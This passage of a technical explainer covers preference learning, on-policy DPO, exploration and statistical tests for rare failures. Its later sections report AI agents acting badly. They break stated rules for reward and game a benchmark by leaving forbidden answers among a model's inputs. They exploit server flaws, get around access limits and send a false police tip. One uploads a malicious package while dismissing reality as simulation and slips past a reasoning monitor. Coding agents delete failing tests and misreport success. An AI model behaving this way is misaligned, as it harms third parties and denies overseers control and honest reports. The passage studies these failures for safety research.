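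A linear learner can have the right features and still choose badly if the true reward is not linear in them. In the three-response example, let the features be the shares of plain explanation and technical detail in an answer. Suppose people like a mixture best, so the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 1. Annotators would still prefer response 2 to response 1 about 98.9% of the time, so testing the learner on further comparisons of those two responses could not reveal the error. The learner would again give response 3 about 98.9% of the time, but it would now lose nearly 4.5 points compared with always giving response 2.

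## Collecting new labels as the model changes

In the last example, a linear learner gave response 3 about 98.9% of the time, although no comparison included it. Collecting new labels on the trained model's responses would show the developer this mistake. If annotators judged 1,000 pairs of these responses, about 22 pairs would contain both response 2 and response 3, and annotators would prefer response 2 in nearly all of them. The learner would still need a richer class of rewards to fit this preference.

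Researchers call this on-policy learning because the labels describe responses from the current policy. Large developers already collect labels this way. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) reports that the Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million public comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more in roughly weekly rounds during training.

### How one round improves the next

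Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version of this process. In each round, prompts come from a fixed distribution, the current policy generates two responses to each, and annotators label the pairs. The learner then minimizes the DPO loss on the newest batch only, with the original model as the reference policy throughout. Each policy in their class has weights θ. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(θ·φ(x, y)) and normalizes. The target is the best policy under a KL penalty, and the error r is the distance between the learned weights and the target's weights.

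Coverage depends on this distance. At a distance r, the feature coverage coefficient of the target is at most e^(2r), which falls to 1 as the policy approaches the target. If we set all other factors to 1, the error after a round with n comparisons satisfies

r_new² ≤ e^(2r_old) / n

The table applies this formula to a policy that starts at a distance of 5, with 22,000 comparisons per round.

| Round | Error before | Coverage coefficient | Error after |
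|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.0069 |

The first round makes the policy only roughly right, but that is enough to make the second batch about 3,000 times as informative. By the same formula, a learner that took all 66,000 comparisons from the original model would have an error of 0.58 and would need about 470 million comparisons to match the on-policy result.

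Kim and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, the error of on-policy learning shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. If C is the coverage coefficient at the start and R is the largest possible initial distance, then, ignoring other factors, reaching an error of ε takes about the larger of C · log(R/ε) and R²/ε² comparisons in total. Offline learning needs C/ε². In the hard case behind their offline lower bound, the best policy gives many responses about equally often, but the original model gives nearly all of them very rarely. In offline learning, every further gain in precision means waiting for those rare responses again, while in on-policy learning the wait occurs only in the early rounds.

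The first batch can still be too large to collect. It would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ comparisons if the initial distance were 20 and the coefficient reached its upper limit. The theorem also assumes that the linear class contains the target and that responses vary in every feature direction under the target policy.

The KL penalty is part of the reason a good policy collects good data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that a policy's coverage of the best policy improves as its regret on the penalized objective falls. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of β = 1, a regret of 0.1 limits the average coverage coefficient to about 1.9. With β = 0.1, the same regret allows a coefficient of up to 485 million, so the result guarantees little when the penalty is weak. Without a penalty, a policy could have almost no regret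 and still never produce the best response, for example by always giving the second-best one.

### Evidence from language models

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts, using a reward model instead of people to label the responses. They compared three on-policy rounds of DPO with three passes through a fixed data set, and measured win rates, corrected for response length, on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

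| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

The on-policy model finished about 4 points ahead. It also received new labels in every round, so some of its lead may come from having more labels rather than better-placed ones. On several tests of knowledge and reasoning, the offline model matched or slightly outperformed it.

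*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger difference. Its online method won 17.7% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons, while the best offline method won 9.4%. The paper also illustrates how poor offline coverage can be. The average KL divergence between two Gemma chat models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, was 456, which implies an average coverage coefficient of at least 10¹⁹⁸.

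Repeated rounds can bring back over-optimization if each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy. Kim and colleagues point out that the penalty then weakens with every round, so five rounds with β = 0.1 lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.02. In their experiments, one such method peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The drop is small, but a version that corrected for the moving reference kept improving, reaching 44.1%.

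### Combining old and new comparisons

Developers usually want to keep the comparisons they already have. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train on new comparisons together with samples from a fixed data set. Their method collects new labels, unlike HyPO, which samples new responses without labelling them.

With linear rewards, how much the old data help depends on how many feature directions they leave poorly covered. If there are d features and d_hyb poorly covered directions, regret after T new comparisons is of order √(d · d_hyb/T), up to logarithms and a factor for the reward range. If there are 100 features and the old data cover all but 4 directions well, the same guarantee takes 1/25 as many new comparisons as it would with no useful old data. The old data can help even if they contain only mediocre responses, provided those responses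 vary in the right features.

Bose and colleagues describe this as beating the lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning, both of order d divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. But those bounds describe the worst problems for each approach, while the hybrid bound is better only when the old data are useful. In a simulation with 500 old comparisons, too few for offline methods to do well, the hybrid method had lower regret than its competitors at the same total number of comparisons.

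### Exploring on purpose

On-policy DPO discovers a response only if the current policy produces it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that discovering a better response this way can take time exponential in 1/β, even when there are only two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO may have a regret of at least 1/8 throughout the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. With β = 0.01 and one comparison per round, that is about 134,000 comparisons. The better response is so rare under the reference policy that annotators may never see it. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result, which requires a first batch large enough to overcome poor coverage.

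The remedy is a small change to the DPO loss. Xie and colleagues pair each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and add

α · (sum of log π(y | x) over the reference policy's responses)

Training minimizes the loss, so this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives and shifts it to others. It does the opposite of the cross-entropy term that protects offline DPO. The shift is less dangerous here because annotators soon see the new responses, and training on their labels lowers the probability of the bad ones again.

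With this term, the number of comparisons needed grows with coverability, the best coverage any data distribution could achieve, instead of with the reference policy's coverage. Coverability is at most 2 in the two-response example, but it can still be enormous for free text.

Xiong and colleagues use two policies instead. The main policy gives the best responses it can, and the second, called the enhancer, chooses responses whose rewards relative to the main policy's are most uncertain. A limit on KL divergence keeps the enhancer from moving further than the expected information justifies. The method doesn't need old data with good coverage. With d features, it needs on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons for a regret of ε, where γ is again the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. For 100 features, weights and feature vectors of length at most 1, and a regret of 0.1, this is about 26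 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The practical benefit of deliberate exploration is less certain. After three rounds, Xie and colleagues' method scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the exploration term. They warn that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points.

### Which comparison to request

The matrix Σ that Zhu and colleagues use to measure uncertainty also gives a rule for choosing the next comparison. The learner should request a label for the prompt and pair of responses whose feature difference v has the largest value of

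vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v

Suppose the two responses differ only in accuracy in 10 of 1,000 existing comparisons, and only in clarity in the other 990. The rule selects a pair that differs in accuracy. Ten more comparisons of such pairs would double the evidence about accuracy, while ten drawn in the old proportions would include, on average, only 0.1 comparisons that differ in accuracy.

This rule leaves out how predictable the answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a comparison is informative if the two options' features differ greatly and the outcome is not nearly certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for the same feature difference, a comparison with even odds provides about 38 times as much information about the weights as one with a reward gap of 5. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore favours near-ties,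 and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses upper and lower confidence bounds on rewards to guide data collection.

Prioritising near-ties for labelling could be a mistake for rare disasters, because the learner uses its current reward model to estimate which comparisons are close. If that model scores a fatal instruction far above a safe one, the learner will request a label for a different comparison, even though a single label on this one would probably expose the error. A rule based only on feature differences avoids this problem, but it cannot detect uncertainty about a feature missing from its list.

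Carefully choosing what to label may not be worth the effort for ordinary prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an active selection rule with random selection in online DPO, using equal numbers of labels, and found random selection to be a strong baseline. One plausible reason is that a modern model's own responses already provide informative comparisons.

### Reaching rare prompts

Kim and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Xiong and colleagues all draw prompts from a fixed distribution. Their methods improve coverage of responses to those prompts, but they don't make rare prompts more common. Over the three rounds in the first table, a one-in-a-million poisoning prompt has about a 94% chance of never appearing, regardless of how much the policy improves.

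Choosing prompts as well as responses could solve this. Kim and colleagues propose an experimental design that selects both before training starts, to minimise the largest uncertainty. The learner takes half of each batch from this design and half from the current policy, and needs only two rounds. If e is the root-mean-square reward error on the design's data, measured relative to the design's average response to each prompt, then the corresponding error for any response to any listed prompt is at most d · e, where d is the number of features. With 10 features and an e of 0.001, this limit is 0.01, even for a listed prompt that users send one time in a million.

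This guarantee requires linear rewards, known features and a list of all possible prompts. The algorithm must also solve a separate optimization problem for every prompt on the list, which is impossible for free text. A developer could apply the idea to a smaller list, for example by simulating emergency calls or asking toxicologists to write questions about poisoning. But somebody would have to think of each kind of emergency in advance, and the invented questions would have to resemble real ones in the features that matter.

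Another option is to search real traffic with a detector and send the prompts it flags to annotators. Let p be the frequency of the event, h the share of true cases that the detector finds, and f the share of other prompts that it wrongly flags. The number of flagged prompts per true case is

1 + f(1 − p)/(hp)

If p is one in a million and h is 90%, as in the earlier illustration, finding 100 true cases requires scanning about 111 million prompts. A chatbot with 10 million prompts a day would receive that many in 11 days. The false-alarm rate determines how many other flagged prompts people would have to review.

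| False-alarm rate | Flagged prompts to check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 111,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in a million | 210 |

At one minute per prompt, labelling takes about 1,850 hours for the first row and about 3.5 hours for the last. Even the first takes far less time than labelling 100 million random prompts.

The detector's missed cases may be a bigger problem than its false alarms. If it misses a random 10% of poisonings, the ones it catches are probably similar enough to the missed ones to provide useful labels. If it misses every poisoning described in a certain language, annotators never see those prompts, and running the detector for longer doesn't help. The feature-difference rule could serve as a second detector, because it needs no labels and no list of known emergencies. It would flag an unfamiliar poisoning question with unusual features, but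 not one that the model represented much like a question about a headache.

Developers must also avoid weighting the examples back to their natural frequency during training, which would undo the benefit. If they add 100 poisoning labels to 100,000 ordinary ones, poisonings make up about 0.1% of the data, and the prompt coverage coefficient for the event falls from a million to about 1,000. With the weighting, those 100 labels together would count for no more than a tenth of one ordinary label.

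### When a trial could be catastrophic

Exploration is relatively safe when the output is text and annotators read it before anyone acts on it. A fatal first-aid instruction then uses up one label but harms no one, provided that the annotator recognizes the danger. Exploration is more dangerous for an agent that administers drugs or controls a power grid, because the harm happens before anyone can label the result.

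The theorems on exploration do not limit this harm. Xie and colleagues guarantee low regret for the best policy produced during training, which they select afterwards with validation data. Earlier policies can be much worse. Xiong and colleagues say they can choose the enhancer freely because they do not worry about how badly it performs. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where a poor response wastes only an annotator's time.

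If an agent tries an untested action on 1% of its steps, and one in 100 untested actions causes irreversible harm, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without causing such harm. Establishing safety by trial is also slow, because it takes about 30,000 independent trials without irreversible harm to be 95% confident that an action causes it less than once in 10,000 times.

An agent can learn from trying dangerous actions in a simulator if the simulator reproduces their consequences accurately, which is hard to check for events that have never happened. The agent can also ask a mentor for advice before acting, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues, so nobody has to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous.

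## How trained models behave outside their training situations

The bounds in the earlier sections describe the worst behaviour that training data leave possible. Trained models may behave much better, and finding out requires measuring their behaviour. Preference data are only one influence on that behaviour, because developers also train current models with reinforcement learning on task rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a job may have learned to do so from the task reward, so the failure is not by itself evidence about preference data.

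Some leading reward models fell well below chance on reWordBench, even though only the wording was new. This is close to what the worst-case bounds permit. A policy can generalize better or worse than the reward model used to train it, so it needs separate tests.

### A rule learned on some tasks and tested on others

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any permitted strategy. In one, an agent must complete computing jobs and can send some to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service keeps answering beyond the limit, so an agent that ignores the limit gets more real work done.

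Shen trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on the task reward alone. A second copy lost 1 point of reward if its record contained any violation. Neither copy saw demonstrations of permitted strategies. Such a penalty changes which strategy is best only if it is larger than the extra reward from cheating. If the best violation earns 0.9 and the best permitted strategy earns 0.6, the penalty must be more than 0.3. The table gives results on the request task, and each figure is based on 48 attempts.

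| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done under a higher limit, out of 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last row matters because a model could avoid violations by rarely using the service. The penalized model, however, made more requests when the instructions allowed more.

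Shen then tested models trained on two resource tasks in workflows for releasing a finished product. In one workflow, the owner changes the validation rule after a report has passed, so the agent must get a new report before publishing. On 32 new tasks of this kind, the penalized model finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. In a harder version, where the approval message itself creates new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%.

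The prompts, the correct actions and the full trajectories were all missing from training. A coverage coefficient based on probabilities would therefore be infinite, and the bounds would not rule out failure on every attempt, but the penalized model did far better than that. A plausible explanation is that the old and new tasks share a feature, since both include a statement of what the agent may do. Feature coverage would predict this kind of transfer, although nobody has measured which features the network uses.

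The test conditions still differ from those of a rare emergency. The same method produced the training and test tasks, the instructions stated the rules, and software detected every violation during training. The comparison model had also learned to break rules, so part of the 36-point difference comes from the penalty preventing the model from learning to do the same. A safe completion rate of 62.5% is also poor if a violation could be catastrophic.

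Bad habits also generalized. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded cheating, a model trained on task reward alone gained reward by cheating in 97.9% of attempts on the request task after 128 updates. On BaitBench, an outside benchmark, a model trained only on the two resource tasks left forbidden test answers among the inputs to a statistical model, whose error was almost zero until Shen hid those answers. One submission doesn't establish a rate, but the model before training excluded the answers. This stage of training used no preference data, so the task reward is the likely cause.

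### Safety training under a new reward

A reward based on what users like is closer to preference learning. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) using the predicted satisfaction of simulated users as the reward. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded answers with harmful long-term consequences. For example, an aspiring fashion model might want encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. The other users' feedback roughly matched their real interests.

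A separate language model scored how harmful each answer was. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful the answers were for gameable users than for other users, then correlated the largest gap during training with model size.

| Setting | Correlation between model size and harm gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

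Larger models were safer as therapists and more harmful in the other two roles. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

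The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, not from size alone. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The training method, GRPO, generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the others. It can reinforce a harmful response only if the model produces one, so it helped that safety training had made such responses rare. This agrees with Shang and colleagues' analysis, in which a response's score changes in proportion to its probability.

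The protection depends on how training selects its examples. Eshuijs and colleagues contrast their setup, which draws five responses per prompt, with an earlier one that drew 160 and trained only on the ten best and ten worst. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of appearing among five draws and an 80% chance among 160. If it appears among the 160 and scores highly, it is likely to be one of the ten that training reinforces.

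No coverage guarantee implied that any of these models would remain safe, because the reward for gameable users was wrong. The larger therapy models therefore did better than the bounds guarantee, while the bounds do not rule out failures like those in the advice results. Safe answers could also score highly, though, so the therapy models could stay safe without losing reward.

Tests run before training were mostly poor predictors of later harm. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a harm gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model later became more harmful than the two smallest models. Six of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined also predicted harm poorly. The seventh, which measures sycophancy, predicted it well only in the advice setting.

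The users were simulated, and the rewards came from a language model whose judgments often differed from those of a second model. The harm scores are more reliable because they matched human ratings almost as closely as the human ratings matched one another. It is not known whether the reversal also occurs in much larger models.

### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes failures of deployed-scale agents outside a designed experiment. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*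 that the model that submitted the form sent a police department an invented tip. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

These cases show that such trajectories occur, but not how often. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. It is also unclear from the descriptions whether training included similar obstacles, so we can't be confident that the prompt, the response or the trajectory was missing from the training data. Almost any result, including these, would be compatible with the worst-case bounds.

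Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four more serious incidents, all of which happened during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real.

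Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Such a situation may also have been rare in training. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts if each run counts as one transcript. But when Anthropic recreated parts of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

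The comparison is rough because the transcripts come from many models and kinds of task, but it shows how a tiny average failure rate can coexist with a very high rate in one unusual situation, as the e/p bound for rare prompts allows. The model did retain some restraint, since in experiments that replayed the incident with altered evidence, it stopped when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous.

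Two newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of the recreated exercises, always after writing that the environment was simulated. It was in fact simulated, so it is unclear how the models would behave on a real system.

Anthropic also examined training and found no single cause of the incidents. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained some of the same biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. But this reasoning did not become more frequent during training, and adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a separate test. This evidence doesn't establish whether preference data contributed to the incidents.

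Anthropic tested automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on three incidents. They would have caught two, but not the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Running such a monitor on more transcripts would not help it find more cases of this kind.

Failures also occur in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Coding is among the most common uses of these models, so a lack of similar prompts in training is unlikely to explain these failures. A reward for appearing to finish the task could produce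 the same behaviour, though the session records alone are not enough to confirm this.

### What a test without failures establishes

Developers try to find such failures before release, but a test has the same weakness as a training set. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

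p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. The table applies the rule to a chatbot that receives 10 million prompts a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

Shen's penalized model committed no profitable violations in 48 attempts at the request task, so its true violation rate on that task could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Repeated attempts at one task are even weaker evidence about new tasks, because the 6% bound would apply to new tasks only if the attempts were independent draws from the whole range of tasks.

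The rule also applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials. If C is the prompt coverage coefficient, with the test set in place of the training set, the failure rate in use is at most C times the rate in the test. A clean test therefore limits it to about

3C/n

If poisoning prompts make up one in a million prompts, C is a million. Bounding the failure rate on them at 10% would take 30 million random prompts without a failure, or 30 poisoning prompts without a failure. If the test leaves out a situation completely, C is infinite and the test gives no bound on the failure rate there.

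Even a test about the right subject can differ from real use in ways that affect behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents behaved in safety evaluations and in similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

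These evaluations made the models look less safe than they were, which is a less dangerous error than the reverse. But a model that correctly guesses a test's purpose could behave better during the test than in real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The 3/n rule cannot correct for a difference between how a model behaves in tests and in real work.

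### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test can provide more information if it records how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a harmful output, even if the model usually refuses. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

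Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that log(1/Q(n)) often falls as a power of n. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of prompts.

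For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a harmful-output probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The size of the probability's base-10 logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Probability of harm for the worst prompt | Source |
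|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A conventional test with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which makes a model look safer than it is.

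A smaller experiment sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

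The largest extrapolation in these experiments was by a factor of 1,000. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and then serves 10 million a day would need to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000 for the first day alone. The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications.

The forecast can miss rare emergencies even if the distribution stays the same. If none of the 1,000 test prompts is about a poisoning, the ten highest probabilities all come from other prompts, so the forecast will be the same whether the model gives poisoned patients the right instruction or the fatal one.
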